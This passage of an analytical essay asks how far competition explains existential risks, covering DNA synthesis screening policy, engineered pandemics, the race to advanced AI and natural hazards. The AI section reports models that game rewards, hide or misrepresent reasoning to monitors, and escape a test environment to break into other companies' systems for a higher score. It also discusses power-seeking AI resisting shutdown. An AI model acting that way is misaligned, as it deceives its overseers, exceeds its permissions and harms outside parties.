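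Many of the largest DNA suppliers already screen orders despite the competitive pressure not to, but suppliers have still asked for a law. An open letter of 3 June 2026, published in the biotechnology magazine GEN as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), called on legislators to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. The signatories included leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation (2026), which helped to organise the letter. The manufacturers' support is stronger evidence than the AI companies' that competitors will accept a common rule, because the rule would mainly bind the manufacturers, who would pay for the screening.

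On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a DNA screening policy that covers only recipients of federal money for life-science research. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, they must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening software that a government agency has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

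Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier, and a person planning an attack is unlikely to be using federal funds. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and those with both kinds of customer do not have to screen them all. If half the orders in the example came from federally funded laboratories, the two companies would screen those but have the same incentive as before to skip screening the other half.

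Congress could close this gap. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require screening by every supplier that sells to American customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects this requirement could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape a rule to suit themselves. For example, a large supplier might welcome requirements that its smaller rivals cannot afford.

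### People who want destruction

In March 1995 members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the world was about to end. The cult had plenty of money and several trained scientists, and had tried for years to make biological weapons, but it is not known to have killed anyone with these weapons.

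Aum had enemies, but it was not trying to keep up with another group making the same weapons, so no agreement between such groups would have stopped it. It attacked the subway when it expected a police raid, after voters had rejected all its candidates in a 1990 election. Asahara's followers came close to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. The coordination test is of little use for such people, because they want the outcome that everyone else would coordinate to prevent.

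Competition can give more people the means to engineer a pandemic. DNA suppliers compete on price, manufacturers compete to sell machines that let laboratories make their own DNA, and AI companies compete to release models that are more capable in biology. All of this helps medicine, so few people would want to stop it. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies supply DNA as a service, instead of letting anyone buy a machine. Governments could monitor a few companies more easily than thousands of machines, but customers would probably pay more because there would be less competition.

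### How likely an engineered pandemic is

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance that an engineered pandemic would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 30, far higher than for nuclear war. Estimates were lower in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, where the median expert gave a 3 percent chance that an engineered germ would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 1 percent chance that one would cause extinction. Superforecasters gave 0.8 percent and 0.01 percent. The two groups' extinction estimates differed by a factor of a hundred, so neither deserves much confidence.

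In 2025 the institute asked biologists and biosecurity experts about a smaller disaster, a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Over ten years, those rates amount to risks of about 3 percent and about 14 percent. Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists before 2030, but a model had done so by the time the institute published the results.

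The experts thought that compulsory DNA screening and stronger safeguards on AI models could together bring the annual figure back down to 0.4 percent. Both measures burden the companies that adopt them, so a competitor may skip them.

A high score on a test does not prove that a model could help an amateur succeed in a laboratory. Aum's scientists had textbooks and still failed. The signatories of the June letter called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed", but saw a real possibility that AI would erode the knowledge barriers that have held such people back.

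Competition therefore has a different share in each route:

| Route | If the actors coordinated | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| State weapons programmes | Most of the military purpose would disappear, though scientists and generals would still want funds | Competition is the main cause, but fear of American cheating was probably a minor part of it |
| Research on enhanced pathogens | Many scientists would still think the benefits worth the risk | Competition adds haste and duplication to a risk that exists without it |
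| Mirror bacteria | Little would change at present | Competition has played almost no part so far, but mistrust between governments could start a race |
| Unscreened DNA sales | Most suppliers would probably screen | Competition is a large part of the reason for the gap |
| Deliberate mass killing | The killers would want the same thing | Competition does not supply the motive, but it spreads the means and weakens the safeguards |

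## The race to advanced AI

Someone who releases a deadly germ on purpose is not trying to beat a rival. AI developers are, and they often give competition as the reason they cannot slow down. The explanation has five steps:

1. The first developer to build AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work will gain a great deal.
2. Making such a system safe takes time.
3. Rivals are close enough to overtake anyone who takes that time.
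4. Developers therefore train, use or release systems that they would otherwise hold back.
5. One of those systems could cause an existential catastrophe.

AI could be dangerous even if some of these steps were false. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats racing as an amplifier of other dangers. People can misuse AI, and AI can pursue goals its makers did not intend, whether or not anyone is racing. The paper lists accidents and corporate indifference as separate amplifiers, though it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is indifferent or under competitive pressure.

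### The prize and the distance between rivals

Investors and governments expect a large prize. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), about 40 percent of the stock market now depends on the belief that AI will pay off. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Such expectations can start a race even if they are wrong, and they may be. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think spies would soon erase any country's lead.

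It is harder to tell how close the rivals are. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than those they sell. Neither company can be sure how good the other's unreleased models are. American companies and officials also worry about China, whose developers were closing the gap in July with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

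### What safety work costs

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He saw little point in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compared studying them to learn about dangerous AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

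An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to improve security.

Developers also face a choice between speed and safety when they decide how to train a model. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, has driven much of the recent progress, but models trained this way also get better at earning rewards by cheating, sometimes by bypassing safety rules. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Developers could rely less on reinforcement learning, but their models would probably be less capable.

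Companies would do some safety work, such as alignment research, even if they cared only about sales, because customers want a model that follows instructions. A race mainly threatens precautions that customers would never notice.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The most direct evidence for the fourth step comes from Anthropic's safety policy. In February 2026, the company dropped its promise to stop training any model that reached certain thresholds unless it could be sure the model was safe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, called the change the most significant to the policy so far.

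Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
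- **Every close competitor is careful.** It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic considers a model highly capable if it could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has roughly doubled the pace of progress. When rivals are close and careless, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

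Anthropic commits to waiting if it has no close rival or if its rivals are careful, and otherwise keeps the option of going ahead. This comes close to a written answer to the coordination test. The leader in the 2013 race model behaves similarly when everyone knows everyone's strength, taking as many precautions as its lead allows.

However, Anthropic wrote that rivals had not yet put it in this position, so the policy describes a pressure Anthropic expects. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive", and said Anthropic employees had never described the earlier promise as depending on other companies. Competition is also a convenient explanation, because a company that only wanted to make money could give it too.

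Many employees agree with the companies' explanation. In July 2026 more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. According to Axios, they said no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, so the petition is not fully independent of the companies' account.

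Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks why coordination is so difficult. Four of the people who seem to be giving in to the pressure to race say themselves that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. The four could meet and talk, but they answer to investors, and an agreement among them would not bind a company in another country.

### Models that companies held back

In November 2026, more than two dozen sources told Mills about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety. A company with no rivals can also endanger the public to save money, as the owner of both companies in the first section's example did, so competition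 would not necessarily be to blame for that choice.

Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had stopped releasing new advanced models to the general public so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In an essay that day, he also disclosed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). OpenAI had paused training in July, after its AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Neither company waited for its rivals to agree to do the same, which is evidence against the fourth step.

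A pause in releases may hurt a company less than it seems to. The company need not fall behind in research, because it can keep using an unreleased model to write code and help design the next one. A pause also doesn't necessarily keep the public safe. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the models that broke into other companies' systems in July were unreleased.

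### When the market rewards caution

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on news of the pause. One rise in a share price is weak evidence that markets reward safety, since investors may have taken the pause as a sign of how powerful the next model was, but it does show that caution is not always expensive.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies compete to be responsible. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. According to Amodei, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and customers and the media can have a similar effect. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this, but also concedes that commercial competition creates a very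 real race to the bottom.

Insurers could add to the pressure, since they have good reason to charge careless developers more for covering damage by AI agents. But no insurer could pay for human extinction and nobody would be left to make a claim, so premiums would not reflect that risk. Similarly, customers notice when an AI agent deletes their files, but they can't see that a model has slightly raised the chance of a catastrophe.

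Rivals are also good at finding each other's faults. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's released models for dangerous behaviour, and each published weaknesses it found in the other's. A sole developer would have no competitor with the same skills and a reason to look for its mistakes. But rivals can only test systems they have access to, which excludes most unreleased models.

### Agents that left their test environments

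In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the internet. According to Axios, they broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a test of hacking ability. An August 2026 investigation by the evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

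Anthropic disclosed four break-ins of its own between July and September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the company said that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but that a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models dismissed evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

Error explains these incidents better than competition does. Nobody at either company wanted the agents to escape. Even without rivals, a developer would have reason to test how well its models can hack, and reinforcement learning would have taught the agents to seek high scores. Amodei has warned against dismissing the July attack as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry. Those incidents could result from a training method the companies have in common as easily as from pressure to hurry.

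Competition may still have contributed if haste led developers to give agents more freedom than they could safely control. Showing this would require evidence that a company knew its test environments were weak and used them anyway to save time. Under the coordination test, part of the danger would then be a result of the race. Without such evidence, the break-ins show that alignment and containment are unreliable, which makes haste more dangerous whatever caused these failures.

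None of the break-ins came close to an existential catastrophe. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even that would be endurable in Bostrom's sense. To cause an existential catastrophe, AI would also have to stop people from regaining control.

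Rendall and colleagues explain that an AI system could resist its makers without hating them, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off. It might spread copies of itself over the internet or persuade people to leave it running. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident that such AI poses a large existential risk, or that it poses none.

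### Whether the United States and China are racing

Governments could make these dangers worse by racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues say that a rival may overtake a country that races, that the race may lead to war, and that humanity may lose control of AI. A race would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for rivals to work together on safety.

President Trump and other American officials have spoken of AI as a race, but Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, at least judging by what it says and does in public. Neither country has imposed the secrecy and controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. The United States has even let Nvidia sell some of its advanced H200 chips to China under some conditions.

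Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe it, but much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which can use the threat of China to argue against regulation.

Public behaviour is imperfect evidence of what a government is doing. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for years, and China could have plans it does not announce. An AI project on the scale of the leading American ones would be harder to hide, because it would need enormous data centres and many advanced chips.

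If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, American haste is still a result of competition, although the fear behind it is mistaken. Better information about China might then achieve much of what a treaty would. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if American leaders keep insisting that a race is under way.

States already compete in their use of AI. CFR's *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* cites a report that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the US National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. A government can want better spying tools without wanting superintelligence, although the same companies and models may serve both purposes.

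### The case for racing

Some people accept that AI is dangerous and conclude that the United States should develop it faster. Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety when the danger was greatest, and could negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength. If a dictatorship won the race instead, superintelligence might help it stay in power forever, which would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

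Amodei shares part of this concern. In his November essay, he rejects stopping AI development, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he calls for slowing down and for cooperating with China on safety. The Trump administration has argued against regulation by citing the danger of falling behind.

Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes too much. China would have to let the United States build superintelligence without attacking it first, and then accept American terms or lose a confrontation without doing more harm than the United States could bear. The American government would have to care enough about safety to use its lead to improve it, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does. An American monopoly could also help someone become a dictator in the United States.

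Racing can also reduce the total time available for safety work. Suppose, for example, that it increases America's lead from 6 months to 12 but makes dangerous AI arrive two years sooner. American developers would gain six months for safety work late in development, but everyone would lose 24 earlier months. Racing would help only if one late month were worth more than four earlier ones. This is possible, because if weak models reveal little about powerful ones, a month with a powerful model could be worth much more than four without one. But the leader would have to spend the extra six months on safety and stay ahead of its rivals while it did so.

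### War between powers that use AI

A race could also lead to a catastrophic war, even if every AI system did what its owners wanted. Rendall and colleagues worry that AI could speed up warfare so much that leaders would have little time to think in a crisis. A state that was losing ground might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. One side might enter a confrontation without realising that its rival had already broken into its computers.

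AI might threaten a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. It could help an enemy find missile submarines and mobile launchers, or build defences that stop nearly every missile. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if the attacker had superintelligence. But fear of an attack could still lead a country to strike first, as in Schelling's examples.

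Nuclear weapons also make it dangerous to attack a rival's data centres. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China starting a war over research that looks harmless. They think an attack is more likely if one country's AI is visibly improving itself very quickly. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its territory.

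A more unusual danger is that AI systems acting for different states might fail to reach a settlement that would benefit both sides. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that neither intelligence nor alignment would reliably prevent this. The American and Soviet governments both considered nuclear war a moral catastrophe and still came close to one over Cuba in 1962.

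Suppose two AI systems must divide resources worth 100, and a war would leave each with 10. The first offers the second 30 and refuses to offer more. The second refuses anything below 40, because a reputation for rejecting unfair offers usually brings better ones. They go to war, although both would have preferred a 65–35 split to getting 10 each. Even if both systems understood this, each might be unable to abandon a commitment it had already made.

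People from different societies disagree about what is fair. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. University students in Western countries usually offered 42 to 48 percent on average, but average offers in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent. Torges suggests that AI systems with different training could likewise learn incompatible ideas of fairness, or disagree about whether a threat is a bluff.

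Competition creates the conflict of interest behind this danger, but developers could reduce the danger by training their systems to bargain in compatible ways. This is easier if one developer is clearly ahead, because the other can see what the leader has chosen and adapt. In a close race, each may commit to an approach before it knows what the other has chosen.

AI could also make peace easier. It might help monitor arms agreements, and it might reason more calmly than frightened leaders. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, advanced AI systems might be able to make credible commitments that people cannot. A state could use that ability to prove it will keep a treaty, or to make a threat it can't take back.

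### If a lone developer would fail too

If alignment is hard enough, even a developer with no rivals could lose control of its AI. Competition might then add to the risk only by reducing the time available for safety work. How much that matters depends on how quickly the work progresses.

Suppose advanced AI would have an 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if developers did no further safety work. In a race, they would have one year for this work, while a lone developer would take four. The table compares a world in which each year of work halves the remaining risk with one in which each year removes only a twentieth of it.

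| Reduction in danger each year | Danger after one year (race) | Danger after four years (lone developer) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 5% |
| 5% | 76% | 65% |

Competition accounts for 35 of the 40 percentage points of danger in a race if safety work is fast, but only about 11 of the 76 if it is slow. In the slow case, most of the danger comes from the difficulty of the problem.

But a lone developer would not have to stop after four years, because nobody could overtake it. It could keep working until the danger was low, or decide never to build the system. If progress were slow, reducing the risk to 1 percent would take about 85 years. If the developer waited that long, competition would be responsible for nearly all the danger in a race, however hard alignment was.

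The lone developer would have to be patient as well as recognise the danger. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. Anyone who believes this has a strong reason not to wait 85 years, even without a rival. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A binding agreement among all developers might make a pause feasible, but it would not change his view that a pause is undesirable. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

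In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, but does not really argue, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he writes that Anthropic looks good if its methods can solve the problem, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problem is well beyond those methods. A lone developer with Amodei's optimism would probably take a year or two longer than a company in a race. If the problem needed decades, the developer would then go ahead with a system it wrongly believed to be safe, and the disaster would count as bad luck under the coordination test.

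## Risks that competition does not explain

A lone AI developer could cause a catastrophe by mistake, even with no rival to hurry it, and an asteroid could cause one without any human action. Natural dangers are the clearest exceptions to the claim that competition lies behind all existential risk, so their size matters.

### What long survival says about natural risk

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how high the total natural risk of human extinction could be, given how long people have already survived. Nobody can estimate this risk from past cases, because there are none. Adding up the known hazards is unreliable because the list might leave out something that nobody has discovered.

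If the chance of extinction is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is exp(−μt). Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, μt would be about 14, and the chance of surviving this long would be less than one in a million. If it were 1 in 87,000, μt would be 2.3 and the chance would be one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. If they count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, the second limit falls to 1 in 870,000. Over a century, these three rates give risks of about 0.7, 0.1 and 0.01 percent.

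People can ask this question only if their ancestors survived, so a long record of survival might just be luck, as it is in the last of Rönn's sealed rooms. But if people in any room could study their past at any time, nearly all of them would find a short record. If, as before, a sixth of the rooms perish in every generation, and each surviving room makes one study per generation, only about 1 in 80 million studies would come after the hundredth generation.

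Snyder-Beattie and colleagues get a similar result when they assume the ability to study history arises by chance at a constant rate. Correcting for luck then raises their limits by less than a factor of two. The correction could be large only if people needed an almost fixed time, such as 195,000 years, to develop science. They doubt this, partly because some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

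The known hazards are consistent with these limits:

| Event | Average time between events |
|---|---|
| Impact of an asteroid at least 1 km wide | 500,000 years |
| Impact of an asteroid at least 5 km wide | 6 million years |
| Eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres | 17,000 years (an older estimate is 1.1 million) |
| Flood basalt, a vast outpouring of lava | 32 million years |
| Dangerous supernova | 100 million years |
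| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | 170 million years |

Only large volcanic eruptions have an annual probability close to 1 in 14,000, and people have survived them. The largest of the past 2 million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

### Whether the past is still a guide

The calculation assumes that people today are no easier to wipe out than their ancestors were. Baum (2022) objects in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* that modern civilisation depends on systems that earlier people lacked. In 1859 a solar storm disrupted telegraphs. Storms of that strength probably come once every 100 to 500 years, so early humans must have lived through hundreds of them without noticing any harm. A similar storm today could damage power networks, satellites and pipelines, and the long record of survival is no evidence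 of how well a modern country would cope.

The objection is strongest for a collapse of civilisation. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, so by the same one-in-ten standard, its survival is evidence only against a yearly risk above 1 in 4,300. The two centuries of industrial society are evidence only against a yearly risk above about 1 in 90, so the risk could still be high. However, a collapse is existential only if the survivors never recover. Baum considers their prospects very uncertain, while Bostrom and Ord are more optimistic.

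Natural disease is Baum's best example for extinction. A germ that once killed an isolated group and left no trace could now spread around the world by plane. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that a natural disease could pose a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of extinction only if modern conditions had made it at least 14 times as dangerous as before, or 870 times on their strictest limit. Modern conditions would then account for nearly all of the risk.

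Some of Baum's examples still depend on rivalry. Between 1990 and 2018, seven impacts of objects from space prompted some kind of military reaction, and Baum worries that a government could mistake a future one for a nuclear attack. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with American missile-warning equipment, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming it to prepare for an attack. Neither kind of event could start a nuclear war without hostile nuclear powers.

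### Finding and deflecting asteroids

People can do more about asteroids than about any other natural hazard. Shortly before the number of known near-Earth asteroids passed 40,000, NASA put the number found that were wider than a kilometre at 874, with about 50 left to find. According to ESA's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered*, almost 2,000 of the known asteroids have some chance of hitting Earth within a century, but most of these are very small.

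If kilometre-wide asteroids hit Earth once every 500,000 years on average and astronomers have yet to find 5 percent of them, the chance of an undiscovered one hitting Earth this century is about 1 in 100,000. Such an impact would probably not cause extinction. The estimate excludes comets that arrive from the outer solar system with little warning.

Coverage of smaller asteroids is much worse. In February NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, said that about 25,000 asteroids wider than 140 metres orbit near Earth, and that the agency had located about 40 percent of them. The Washington Times (2026) reported that asteroids this size could demolish cities and that there was no ready way to deflect them. NASA is still building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed to find more of them (NASA, 2026).

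Asteroid deflection has worked once, in 2022, when NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and changed its orbit. The European Space Agency's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026) reports that the agency's Hera spacecraft has since reached Dimorphos and found a crater the size of a stadium. But Dimorphos is only about 160 metres wide. A kilometre-wide asteroid would have roughly 250 times its mass, so deflecting one would take a much larger push or many more years of warning.

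### Creating a danger and failing to remove it

Protection from asteroids is a public good, and each country may leave others to pay for it. Assadi notes that an asteroid strike could therefore count as a collective action problem, as could perhaps every other extinction risk. Assadi does not dispute this, but sets early extinction aside.

Failing to remove a danger is different from creating it. An asteroid heading for Earth would still be on its way even if every government in history had cooperated perfectly, though cooperation might help people deflect it. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union would not have built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads if they had never been rivals.

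How much rivalry hinders protection depends on what the protection requires. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), distinguishes three kinds of global public good:

- **Single best effort:** one capable state, or a few, can supply it for everyone.
- **Weakest link:** it depends on the states that contribute least.
- **Aggregate effort:** it depends on what all states do together, as with limiting climate change.

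Deflecting an asteroid is a "single best effort" problem, meaning that one capable country can solve it for everyone. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* describes a scenario in which astronomers find a massive asteroid that will hit Earth in 25 years and almost certainly cause human extinction. A country able to deflect it would pay for the whole mission, even if nobody else contributed, because it would otherwise be destroyed too.

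The incentive is weaker before anyone has found such an asteroid. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that an undiscovered one will kill everybody this century, and a standby system that would certainly stop it costs $20 billion. A country of 300 million people that values each life at $5 million would gain $15 billion on average from the system, so it would not build the system alone. For the world's 8 billion people, the same system would be worth $400 billion. *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book of the same name, warns that countries will tend to supply too little of such goods because leaders would rather have another capable country pay.

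Some countries are paying for protection against asteroids anyway. Besides the American and European missions, China plans its own warning network, including spacecraft to spot asteroids approaching from the direction of the Sun (Jones, *China announces plan to build early-warning system for dangerous asteroids*, 2026).

Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, meaning that it succeeds only if every country succeeds. The last case of naturally spreading smallpox was in Somalia in 1977, and the disease might still exist if health workers had not isolated the patient and vaccinated that person's contacts. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and eradication after that would have been doubtful, according to the Resources commentary. If each of 192 countries has a 99 percent chance of eliminating a disease, the chance that all of them succeed is only 15 percent. Containing a new pathogen is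 hard for the same reason, because one country that fails can reinfect the others.

A country may fail to contain an outbreak because it has too few doctors, which is not a result of competition. If it hides the outbreak to protect its trade, competition is part of the cause.

Counting every failure to cooperate as competition makes the term too broad to help anyone choose a remedy, because competition then contributes to almost all existential risk. Ending a rivalry between nuclear powers removes much of their reason to keep weapons, but it does nothing about an asteroid unless somebody also builds telescopes and spacecraft. Even a single world government might put off paying for them, since its officials would probably have left office before they were needed.

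Asteroid defence could also create a danger. Baum notes that Carl Sagan, Steven Ostro and two colleagues discussed in 1994 how someone might use the same technology to steer a harmless asteroid towards Earth. Baum thinks this unlikely, because anyone who wanted to do so much harm would have easier ways to do it. Still, a country might distrust a rival that alone could move asteroids, even though everyone would need that ability in an emergency.

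### Accidents that nobody foresees

People can also create a danger without competing. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment turns the Earth into strange matter. In other versions, the experiment creates a stable black hole or causes empty space to collapse into a lower-energy state.

Physicists have good reason to think none of this will happen. Cosmic rays, often with more energy than the particles in an accelerator, have been striking the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Mashable's *When dealing with global warming, the size of the risk matters* (2015) puts the upper limit on the yearly risk from strangelets between 0.002 percent and 0.0000000002 percent, and calls even that generous. These two figures, which are limits on the risk rather than estimates of it, differ by a factor of ten million.

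When a safety study finds a very small chance of disaster, the main danger may be a mistake in the analysis. Suppose a study puts the chance at 1 in a billion, but 1 in 10,000 such studies contains a serious error, and the real risk in those cases is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times what the study found. More research can lower that figure only if it makes an error less likely, for example by having a separate team check the result by a different method. An agreement between rival laboratories to slow down would help only if they used the time for such checks.

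### Many independent actors

A small risk grows when many people take it separately. If each of n actors has a probability p of causing a disaster, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of 100 actors independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is 63 percent. With 10 actors it is 10 percent, and with 500 it is over 99 percent. To keep the total below 10 percent with 100 actors, each would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.1 percent.

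The formula does not depend on the actors' motives. They could be careful laboratories that have never heard of each other, or people who might deliberately release a germ. One organisation that ran all 100 laboratories would face the same 63 percent risk unless it closed some or made them safer. Competition adds to the danger only where it increases the number of independent chances for something to go wrong or makes each actor less careful.

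The chance of at least one accident also depends on whether the laboratories' risks are independent. If all 100 laboratories rely on the same faulty safety device, they may all have an accident or none may, and the chance of at least one can be much closer to 1 percent. Avoiding an accident then depends on that one device working.

### Well-meaning people who disagree

The formula for many actors also applies to the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models a group in which each member can take some action alone and wants to do so only if it would benefit everyone. Each member estimates the action's value with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero.

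Suppose an action's true value is −1, and each person estimates it independently with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. If people go ahead whenever their estimate is positive, one person has a 16 percent chance of wrongly acting. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50 percent with four people and 82 percent with ten. The risk grows even though nobody is selfish or biased, because whoever has the most optimistic estimate decides whether the action happens.

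Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so before him. The rabbits went on to ruin huge areas of farmland, though Austin reportedly thought that a few "could do little harm". In a future case, twenty countries might each be able to cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. The planet would cool if one country decided to do this, even if the other nineteen decided against it.

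A fine like the one in the example of the two companies would not address the cause, because nobody in the model is trying to gain at another's expense. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position share what they know and be slower to act alone. Someone who cannot consult the others can still ask what it would mean to be the only one in favour. In one of their examples, a lone decision-maker should act if they estimate the action's value to be above zero, but each of two decision-makers should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1.

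Too much caution also has costs. The post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without everyone's consent usually does more good than harm. The model partly supports this. When an idea is good, excessive caution is less likely to stop everyone if many people can act on it. The curse matters most for mistakes that nobody can undo, so it is a bigger concern for existential risk than for most inventions. It also works in reverse when everyone must consent, since one overly pessimistic government can block a good treaty.

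Rivalry and honest disagreement can be hard to separate. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could cause an explosion of unprecedented power, and at first he decided to tell nobody. After war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, and this started the British project. Rotblat was trying to serve the common good, but he spoke up because of a rival.

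### Comparing natural and human-made risk

Ord's *The Precipice* gives the best-known comparison, in the form of rough estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe over a century:

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
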